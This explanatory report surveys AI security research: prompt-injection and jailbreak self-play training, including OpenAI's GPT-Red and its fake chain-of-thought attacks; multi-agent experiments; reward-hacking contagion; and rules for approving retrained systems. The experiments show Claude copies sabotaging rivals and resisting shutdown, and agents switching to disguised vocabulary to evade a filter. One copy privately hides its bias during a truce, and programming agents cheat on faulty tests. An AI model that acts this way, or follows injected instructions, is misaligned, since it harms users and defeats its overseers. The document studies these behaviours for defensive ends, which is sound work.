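A firewall could enforce a limit outside the model by passing connections only to authorised addresses. If the model tried to attack another service, the connection would fail, whatever the model had learned or been told. The restrictions that OpenAI enforces from outside mostly limit who can use the model. Riley reports that the company first released the model to a select group of approved customers, and that requests through its programming interface must come from approved networks by default. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, links the small release to fears that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.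 These controls don't stop an approved customer's agent from attacking the wrong target.

A firewall has weaknesses of its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in test environments, so whatever barriers surrounded them did not contain them. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its highest category of cyber capability. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model like that might also find a flaw in the firewall. This is much less of a concern for defenders like those in CAGE 2, which can only choose from a short list of actions.

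OpenAI treats training as its primary protection against misbehaviour by its models and monitoring as an additional layer. It monitors all of Astra's use of software tools for outside customers, but found Astra less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers instructed Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. Monitoring may therefore miss some failures of training, which makes a firewall more valuable.

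Relying mainly on training still makes sense for OpenAI, which can't know in advance what each customer has permission to attack. The customer knows this and can set a firewall to allow only those addresses before the model starts. But some limits can't be expressed as a list of addresses. A hospital might allow a test of its records server on condition that nobody opens a patient's file. The firewall has to let the model reach that server, so whether the model opens a file depends on its training, unless the hospital replaces the real records with invented ones for the test.

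## GPT-Red: language models trained to attack and defend

A language model that tests a hospital's records server also reads text that its user didn't write, such as web pages, emails and files. Anyone who can change that text can hide an instruction in it. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker has taken control of it without breaking into anything. This attack, called prompt injection, is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text.

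In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it trained by self-play to write such attacks. OpenAI then used the attacks to train its general model GPT-5.6 to resist them.

### Injections and jailbreaks

Developers train models to rank text by its source. Instructions from the developer outrank those from the user, and text from a tool, such as a search result, should count only as information. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and tries to override higher-ranked instructions, for example to learn a password the developer told the model to keep secret. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. For example, an email might contain instructions for an assistant to send its user's files to an outside address.

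A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce content that its policy forbids, such as advice on making a weapon, usually by disguising the request. Academic work before GPT-Red dealt mainly with jailbreaks, which make a simpler game because a round needs only one message and one reply.

The usual defence is to collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. The model then tends to resist the attacks it has seen but remain vulnerable to variations, as KataGo did with ring-shaped groups. Self-play could keep generating new attacks to train against.

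### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, turned jailbreaking into a self-play game called Self-RedTeam. One round goes like this:

1. The training program draws a plain request from a dataset in which half the requests are harmful and half are harmless.
2. The model plays the attacker and rewrites the request. It should disguise a harmful request, or make a harmless one look suspicious, without changing the intent.
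3. The same model plays the defender and replies. It sees the rewritten request but not the attacker's private reasoning.
4. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.
5. The training program scores both roles and updates the model.

The defender gains for a harmless reply and loses for a harmful one. It also gains for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses for the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of this total, which makes the game zero-sum apart from small extra rewards for using the right format and preserving the intent. If each part is worth one point, the defender earns:

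| Request | Defender refuses | Defender does what it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | +2 |

These rewards favour refusal when the defender is unsure. If a request is harmful with probability q, refusing earns 2q on average and answering earns 2 − 4q, so refusing is better whenever q is above one third. Half the requests in training are harmful, so a defender that couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones at all would do best by refusing everything.

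Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every possible prompt. Suppose one prompt produced a harmful reply, which scores −1 for the defender. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender could score no higher than −1 at equilibrium. Always refusing would score at least 0, so the defender would gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

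Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that this argument guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the defender answers a prompt well nine times in ten, scoring 0.5 each time, and harmfully once in ten, scoring −1. Its average score is 0.35, so the attacker may have no reason to use that prompt, and the defender can still sometimes reply harmfully at equilibrium. Wen and colleagues use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best available reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. In both proofs, a reply counts as safe if the judge scores it as safe, and neither proof shows that training reaches the equilibrium.

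### Safer models that refuse more

Liu and colleagues started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no working safety training. They tested it on disguised harmful requests and on harmless requests that looked suspicious. They mixed ordinary conversation into the training in some versions.

| Version | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.1% | 99.2% |
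| Trained on a fixed set of attacks | 69.5% | 94.4% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 91.8% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary conversation | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Self-play and ordinary conversation | 24.0% | 80.6% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 6.2% | 47.0% |

Each version that resisted more harmful requests also answered fewer harmless ones. Self-play helped the model tell the two apart, since in most versions the number of successful harmful requests fell much further than the number of harmless requests answered. But some of the apparent gain in safety came from the model refusing more often in general.

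Among harmless requests, the last version refused mainly those that resembled attacks. A test that used only harmful requests would miss this problem and make the version look like the best of the six. A test with plainly harmless requests would miss it too, because the version still answered 92% of those. The result depended on the starting model. In later experiments without private reasoning, three Qwen models answered at least 92% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests, while a Llama model with its safety training intact answered 45%.

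Training by self-play alone also made the Llama model worse at ordinary conversation. The rate at which a judge preferred its answers fell from 19.2% to 10.5%, and its average answer shrank to a quarter of its former length. Adding ordinary conversation to the training raised the rate to 16.3%.

### Should the attacker and the defender share weights?

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender share the same weights (the language model's parameters), so training the defender to refuse can also teach the attacker to refuse. In one of eight runs, the attacker began to refuse some requests to write attacks, though it did so less than 10% of the time.

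Liu and colleagues call the attacker's refusals an emergent safety feature, because they make the finished model harder to misuse. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, treat them as a degenerate outcome, because an attacker that won't attack can't teach the defender anything. For training, the view of Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues is more convincing. In the run with the reluctant attacker, the defender let through 26.2% of the disguised harmful requests, slightly more than the 24.0% average across all eight runs, so there is no sign that the refusals came with a safer defender.

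Paulus and colleagues also argue that any model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is unsafe to deploy. Liu and colleagues consider this risk minimal, partly because developers can keep the attacker's prompt secret. But secrecy is weak protection, since other people can try their own prompts.

The three methods differ in more than their weights:

| Method | Weights | Safety rewards | Order of training |
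|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | Zero-sum | Both roles together |
| AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) | Separate | Not zero-sum | Both models together |
| MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) | Separate | Zero-sum | One model at a time, with the other frozen |

An attacker model may still refuse to write attacks even when it doesn't share weights with the defender. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary models often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they first trained their attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies. For their Llama experiments, Paulus and colleagues used an attacker whose safety training had been removed.

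These experiments don't show how much separate weights help on their own. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of disguised harmful requests against a Qwen model to 22.3%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. But that version used both separate weights and a different reward, so either could explain the difference.

### Should the attacker gain whatever the defender loses?

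In a zero-sum version of AdvGame, the attacker would win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. Paulus and colleagues warn that this makes the attacker's task too easy and leaves the defender poorly trained. They therefore reward the attacker only when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The attacker gets no reward for gibberish, so it has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse.

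In MAGIC, which Wen and colleagues describe as asymmetric, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's safety reward, apart from a small adjustment for format. The asymmetry lies in the separate models and the order of play. To discourage the defender from refusing everything, they penalise it for refusing harmless requests, much as Self-RedTeam does. But their judge also counts "controversial" replies as harmful, which encourages the defender to refuse more.

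Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time and tested the resulting Qwen defenders on disguised harmful requests:

| Version | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 69.6% |
| Full AdvGame | 8.5% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 16.6% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 30.8% |
| No averaging of recent versions | 49.5% |

In full AdvGame, the judge picks the better of two replies, and copies of each model with running averages of its parameters generate the training games. The averaging smooths out sudden changes in either player, much as fictitious play does. Training the attacker to find better attacks halved the success rate, but the judging style and the averaging each mattered more, which is surprising for a method built around an attacker and a defender that improve together.

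When the judge scored replies separately, rewards during training looked higher, but safety and usefulness got worse. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models were exploiting errors in the scores. This is plausible, though the two runs used different judges, so their rewards aren't strictly comparable.

AdvGame also uses a KL penalty, like the one in Diplomacy, to keep both models' text close to ordinary language. As a result, the defender rarely practises against attacks that a person couldn't read, and it resists them less well. Against the Qwen defender, two automated methods that write readable attacks succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0% of a set of harmful requests, while a method that adds strings of apparent nonsense succeeded on 25.3%, slightly more than against Self-RedTeam.

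AdvGame didn't eliminate excessive refusals either. Its Llama defender answered 69.9% of suspicious-looking harmless requests, down from 98.8% before training.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI applied the same idea to models that use tools, with far more computing power. It started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and spent roughly as much on it as on the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. The paper *GPT-Red* describes this loop:

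1. The training program picks a task and a defender. The task might be to search the web, answer an email or repair some code.
2. It picks an insertion point, usually the result of one tool call, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tests it on the defender. It usually sees how the defender responds, and it can revise and retest the draft before submitting a final version.
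4. The training program checks whether the final attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. The program inserts a valid attack into the task, and the defender carries on from there.
6. The program scores the attacker on whether it achieved its goal, and the defender on whether it resisted and completed the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The third step makes GPT-Red work more like a human tester, who tries something, watches what happens and adjusts. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack after each reply worked better than sending the same number of independent attacks. GPT-Red also learned to write programs that tried many variants at once. In one case, it found a four-digit secret by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. If each reply halves the range, 14 replies are enough to identify one number in 10,000.

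The rewards in the sixth step are usually not zero-sum, because a defender can complete its task and still obey the attacker. In one published example, an older model correctly answered a question about a company's accounts while uploading its user's login credentials. A person who read only the answer would have noticed nothing wrong. The reward for completing the task is also meant to discourage the defender from refusing everything.

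### Attacks that appeared late

Early in training, the attacker mostly told the defender to ignore its earlier instructions. Later it developed what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. The attacker imitated this reasoning, and the defender treated the text as its own earlier reasoning and carried out the plan it contained. OpenAI had not seen this attack before, though other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time.

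As in hide-and-seek, the more sophisticated tactic would not have appeared in a shorter training run. Attacks of this type succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had already trained to rank its sources of instructions.

In a smaller self-play experiment, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose when the attacker found another, so the rate couldn't show whether the attacker was improving overall. To find out, OpenAI played saved versions of the two models against one another. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, including early ones. This suggests that the attacker wasn't simply cycling through old tactics, at least on the one type of task that OpenAI tested.

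### Collapse onto one style

When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Liu and colleagues had the same problem when they froze the defender. Their attacker learned to turn unrelated requests into requests for disinformation campaigns, which the defender handled badly, and by the end only about half of its rewrites kept the original intent.

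A team can watch for this collapse during training. Liu and colleagues took 100 fixed requests and had the attacker rewrite them at regular intervals. A small language model turned each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers averaged the similarity over all 4,950 pairs of attacks. A rising average means the attacks are becoming more alike. But the measure depends heavily on subject matter, so an attacker that used one trick on 100 different subjects could still look varied.

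OpenAI's remedy was to train GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses, an arrangement related to AlphaStar's league. To test the effect, it trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks that beat each one against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that GPT-Red was adapting to each defender instead of relying on one universal attack. This test is more useful than comparing the attacks' wording because it shows whether learning to stop one attack would also stop the others.

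### Winning through the grader

Some of the attackers' wins were not real security failures. In one exercise, the developer's instructions forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so the defender lost even though its answer was reasonable. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

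In another exercise, the defender had to produce correctly formatted data, and the attacker asked for 50 levels of nested brackets. Language models often miscount brackets nested that deeply, and one missing bracket breaks the format. Miscounting is a real weakness, but it is different from obeying an instruction the defender should have ignored.

This is reward hacking by the attacker, and it can also distort the defender's training. A defender that keeps losing points for replying in Chinese will learn to avoid Chinese, which makes it less useful and no more secure. Reward hacking also affects testing. One of OpenAI's six benchmarks for direct injections consists of short attacks that exploit ambiguity in the instructions or the grader, so a higher score may partly mean that GPT-5.6 has learned the grader's quirks.

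A person could remove many of these cases by reading a sample of the attacker's wins and checking whether the defender had done anything wrong. People did this in at least one of OpenAI's tests, a rerun of human-written attacks against GPT-5.6. The grader recorded one success, which they found was a grading error.

### How robust is GPT-5.6?

The published results use several different denominators. The first four rows of this table are based on scenarios from a public competition in indirect prompt injection in 2025, which OpenAI ran on its own copy:

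| Attacks | Defender | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded | 13% |
| By GPT-Red | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded | 84% |
| By GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 | Attempts that succeeded | Under 4% |
| By people, rerun | GPT-5.6 | Attacks resisted | 100% |
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections in held-out sets | GPT-5.6 | Attacks resisted | Over 50%, up to 89% |

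GPT-Red's advantage over people came partly from being able to test its attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had a single attempt and considerably better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too. OpenAI adds that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

The 84% is a share of scenarios and the figure of under 4% is a share of attempts, so they aren't directly comparable. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 17 attempts. The successes may instead cluster in a few scenarios where the defender is weak, in which case the rest would be much safer. The share of scenarios broken within a fixed number of attempts would show which is closer to the truth.

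The 0.05% failure rate means one failure in 2,000 direct injections, but that average depends on which attacks GPT-Red wrote. When tested only on fake chain-of-thought attacks, GPT-5.6 failed 4.1% of the time, about 80 times as often. That is still much lower than GPT-5.1's failure rate of 94.8% on the same attacks.

The held-out sets were deliberately difficult. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area of work and the whole area of programming with tools. A failure rate of 11% to almost 50% on such attacks shows that the protection weakens considerably outside the training data, though an ordinary attack wouldn't necessarily succeed that often.

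GPT-5.6 resisted all the old human attacks, but GPT-Red could still occasionally break it by writing new ones. KataGo followed the same pattern, and its later history suggests that even the GPT-Red tests may overstate GPT-5.6's robustness. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Testing GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red is therefore a little like testing the repaired KataGo against only the original ring adversary, although GPT-Red can adapt its attack during a test. A harder test would freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it.

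OpenAI designed most of these tests itself. Five of the six benchmarks for direct injections contain attacks from its own attackers, and the sixth came from outside. In its announcement, also titled *GPT-Red*, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 did not become less capable or start refusing legitimate requests, but it also designed the tests for excessive refusal. Self-RedTeam's worst version passed a test with plainly harmless requests, so the choice of harmless requests in OpenAI's tests matters a great deal.

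One test targeted an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, a working system that OpenAI hadn't built. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. The test covered only one system, but it shows that the attacks can work outside OpenAI's training tasks.

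### Limits on the attacker

The training program lets GPT-Red change only one tool result, or a small set of unprivileged files, in each task. GPT-Red can rewrite a web page that the defender visits, but not the search tool or the user's standing instructions. The program usually pastes the finished attack into the chosen place, so this limit holds whatever GPT-Red has learned, like an action mask in network defence. The limit also keeps the attacks realistic, but it gives the defender no practice against an attacker who plants matching text on several websites.

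Other rules require judging the content of an attack. An attack may have to fit a required format or length, and a doctored image must leave the user's original task solvable. A jailbreak must resemble a plausible conversation and can't already contain the forbidden material. OpenAI enforces such rules with ordinary programs and language models. It calls the checks highly effective, but assessed them only qualitatively and gives no error rate.

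The error rate matters more as the defender improves. Suppose a successful attack earns a reward of 1, a failed attack earns nothing, and a certain kind of invalid attack always succeeds if it gets past the checks. If the checks miss 5% of these invalid attacks, each earns 0.05 on average. That is less than a valid attack earns when half of valid attacks succeed, but more than it earns when only 4% do. Checks that were good enough early in training can therefore start to favour invalid attacks later, even if their error rate stays the same.

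OpenAI could estimate the error rate by having people label a random sample of accepted attacks at several points in training. If the labelers found no invalid attacks in a sample of 300, the true share at that point would probably be below 1%. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should come before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and these figures would also be useful in that documentation.

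OpenAI also mixed ordinary tasks into GPT-Red's training to preserve its honesty and its ability to follow instructions. This makes the attacker easier to direct, and OpenAI reports that it responds well to examples and general guidance. But like the ordinary conversation in Self-RedTeam, these tasks encourage good behaviour but don't block any actions.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys. OpenAI takes only the attacks from GPT-Red and uses them to train GPT-5.6 with reinforcement learning, which rewards GPT-5.6 for resisting attacks but not for writing them. This avoids the main objection to shared weights, but OpenAI has to protect both GPT-Red and its stored attacks, because they would work against many systems still in use.

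Keeping a model out of products doesn't contain it during training. Kitson reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) that after several models left their test environments in 2026, OpenAI moved its frontier training offline and replaced the live internet with a stored copy of the web.

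## Copies of one model given conflicting tasks

GPT-Red attacked other models because OpenAI trained it to. Copies of a model can also turn on each other without such training if people give them tasks that can't all succeed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports such an experiment on the company's Claude language models.

In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines. A fourth, shared machine held a Python program, and Anthropic told one copy to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. The copies didn't know about each other at first, and they had enough access to the shared machine to lock one another out. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

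The same model was on every side, but this was not self-play training because nothing carried over from one episode to the next. Tactics couldn't build up over millions of games, as they did in hide-and-seek. The copies came up with everything they did within four hours, using what the model already knew.

All the models began in much the same way. A copy found that something kept undoing its work, assumed this was deliberate, and started to sabotage the other copies while protecting its own changes. The copies stopped each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and planted malicious code, some of it disguised as another copy's work. In some episodes, they later recognised that the others simply had conflicting instructions. They then left apologies in the project's files, removed the sabotage and asked for a person to step in.

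### How the episodes ended

Anthropic counts an episode as settled by force if one copy locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict. Some episodes never settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in all but two or three of its 120 episodes (98%). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, puts the share of episodes settled by force at 61% for Sonnet 4.6 and 60% for Opus 4.6 in its post *When Agents Fight* (2026). Anthropic's text doesn't state these figures, so Hyrax probably read them off a chart.

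Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models still started conflicts, but they were better at ending them than the two older models. Most of their episodes settled within two hours, while dozens with the older models were still unsettled at the end.

### Truces that began with a lockout

In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one copy ended the conflict by force by locking the others out. The lockout was then reversed, and the copies agreed on a truce. Anthropic counts only the final outcome of each episode, so it counts these as truces.

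The copies probably use force before they negotiate because force is quicker. One copy with administrator access can lock out the others in a moment, but a truce requires three copies to notice one another, find a way to communicate and agree. Anthropic observes that more capable models can also use force sooner, so a model can become both better at making peace and faster at attacking.

Suppose two models each reach a truce in 118 of 120 episodes, a score of 98%. Copies of the first exchange messages as soon as they notice each other, while copies of the second lock their rivals out for an hour and then apologise. On a working system, the second model would have left people without service for an hour and perhaps lost data that nobody could restore. Anthropic describes the Mythos models as "often" locking others out first, while a chart caption mentions only "some runs", and the post gives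 no number, though a second chart marks the episodes that went from force to truce. A fuller record would include the time of the first hostile act, how long its effects lasted and whether the copies undid all of them.

The count also makes no distinction between truces. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to build the program in all three languages and keep the fastest version. The copy assigned to Rust proposed measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust, and warned itself in its private reasoning not to be seen choosing them for that purpose. The other two copies lost and gave up their tasks.

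*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that the agents dropped two of the three users' instructions in a deal they made among themselves. At most one user could have had the shared program in their chosen language anyway, so the more serious problem is that the agents made a choice that belonged to the users. A truce in which the agents stopped and asked a person would have avoided this, but the experiment counts both kinds of truce the same way.

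### Is the set-up artificial?

The same commentary points out that the researchers supplied both causes of the conflict, contradictory orders and full access to the system, and that the two rarely occur together in normal use. It concludes that the experiment can show how such conflicts develop but not how often they happen. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, calls conflict "a foreseeable outcome" when systems have competing objectives and the means to act on them.

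Anthropic replies to this only in passing, saying that a behaviour it had seen in real-world deployment inspired the test. The post doesn't describe that behaviour, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published two months earlier, describes a case from the company's internal use. When Mythos 5 agents were working on maths problems, a faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They disguised the names of their programs, launched decoys and wrote scripts that removed duplicates.

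These agents came into conflict because they accidentally shared a workspace, without anyone giving them contradictory orders. This weakens the objection considerably. The objection is still right about frequency, because Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare and had observed only this one, although it monitors most of its internal traffic. The 98% and 61% figures describe what happens once a conflict has begun and do not measure how often conflicts begin.

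The maths case also shows how a conflict can interfere with monitoring. Some agents wrongly concluded that an automatic filter was shutting them down because of certain words in their reasoning. To avoid the filter, they switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary", which could have made their reasoning harder for a monitor to follow.

Researchers could help separate the causes by running three copies on the same machine, first with tasks that don't conflict, and then with conflicting tasks but no power to disable one another's accounts. The second run would also test a limit enforced outside the model, the remedy recommended by most of the security specialists TechRadar quoted.

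### Copies make the same mistake together

A test of one copy would not have revealed any of this. Alone on the machine, the copy would have had no rival to suspect or lock out and might simply have rewritten the program.

Testing one copy also can't show how many copies will fail at once. Suppose each of 30 copies has a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, ten or more copies will almost never make it on the same day. If the copies always fail together, all 30 will make it on one day in 100. The average is 0.3 mistakes a day in both cases, and a test of a single copy would measure 1% in both.

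Several of Anthropic's other experiments suggest that copies are closer to the second case than people would be:

- When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name.
- In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- Agents that shared a queue for a limited resource flooded it with automatic requests, 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.
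- Between three and eight agents sold the same product in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings.

The queue shows how uniformity among copies can cause harm, although it is harmless when they choose the same story title. A single agent that checked the queue 30 times a second might have finished its job sooner, so a test of that agent alone could have counted the tactic as a success.

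Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different instructions and histories and won't all be Claude. That seems right, but an organisation that runs many copies of one model with the same instructions would recreate much of the laboratory setup.

### Cheating that spreads

Copies can also fail together because one imitates another. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. About four fifths were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

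Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, and a cheating agent made its code produce the wrong answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, before there were any submissions to read, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

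After that, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the influence of the record, because a problem that tempted one team member to cheat would tempt the others as well. A later experiment avoids the difficulty by setting the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
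|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is smaller than the gap between 94% and 4%, but still very large. It didn't appear in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another group found the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy a teammate's cheat, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

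Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents said nothing, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Imitation doesn't explain all of this, since 14% of agents in a separate experiment cheated after seeing only six honest teammates fail.

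Warnings helped if they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted messages about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record. Seeing an accepted cheat also had less effect once a new agent took over. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent continued from the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't.

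All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that cheating can spread than that it often does. At least one comparable case has occurred outside a designed experiment. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson recounts that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had set up a hidden message board, and that one of them justified continuing the attack by pointing out that its peers were doing it. Anderson adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for a way to cheat, so it isn't clear how much they influenced one another.

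### Testing and monitoring a group

Anderson finds hardly any tests of groups of agents in the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Vaid recommends that such tests let agents see one another's graded work. Testers would need to run the same agents without contact as well, to find out why they fail together. If isolated copies all make the same mistake, they shared the flaw from the start, and a mixture of models might help. If they make it only after seeing another copy do so, changing what they can see is more likely to work.

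Anderson also argues that a monitor should be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family, because a copy may share their failures. This is a sensible precaution, but a copy can sometimes do the job. In one of Vaid's experiments, the agents and their reviewer were all copies of gpt-5.6-luna, and the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. A different model could hardly have been more accurate. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, nearly all of them after seeing it labelled as rejected. Vaid leaves open whether deleting the rejected cheat from the record would have stopped them.

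## Approving a defence system that keeps changing

All of these tests apply only to the version of an agent that the testers ran. A company might approve a network defender in January, then retrain it in February against an attacker that has learned to beat it. If every retraining requires a full new approval, the defender will spend much of its time waiting while attackers improve, but if the old approval carries over automatically, it will soon apply to a policy that nobody tested. Any rules therefore have to define which changes end an approval.

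### American rules for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most of these need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Some defensive weapons are exempt from this review, such as operator-supervised systems that protect a crewed base from incoming missiles.

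Under paragraph 1.2.c(2), a modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those of the approved version, "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". The paragraph sets no numerical threshold. If the officials had approved a weapon that retrains within stated limits, an update inside those limits might not need a new review, but it probably would if they had approved one particular neural network.

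Section 3 separately requires testing, which must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", a term close to what this reference calls unscripted behaviour. After the first operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must also identify new operating states, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of each one.

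The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of a change that would require re-testing. That is a sensible reading, but retraining might not trigger the directive's extra tests for new operating states. The directive defines an operating state only as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, so a weapon that switches between searching, tracking and firing still has those three states after retraining, even if it now fires at different moments. The general check on safety features would still apply.

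The directive also requires testers to confirm that the algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so the Pentagon wants its weapons to change quickly as well as safely. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the testing in Section 3. Congress must now be told of any waiver.

None of this applies to a network defender, because paragraph 1.1.b(1) excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The original directive also excluded cyberspace systems (Department of Defense, 2012). The rules would cover a learned pilot that could choose its own targets, but not a learned defender of the same air base's computers. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed January 2023 as the latest revision. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need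 an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still calling for an update.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act deals with learning systems more directly. A system that the Act classes as high-risk must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale or into service. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

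For systems that continue to learn in service, Article 43(4) makes an exception for changes "pre-determined by the provider" at the first assessment. The provider must describe these changes and their effect on performance in the technical documentation. The maker of a network defender might declare that it will retrain every month on new attacks, keep the same list of actions and isolate healthy machines no more than once in 1,000 hours. A version that stayed within this plan wouldn't need a new assessment.

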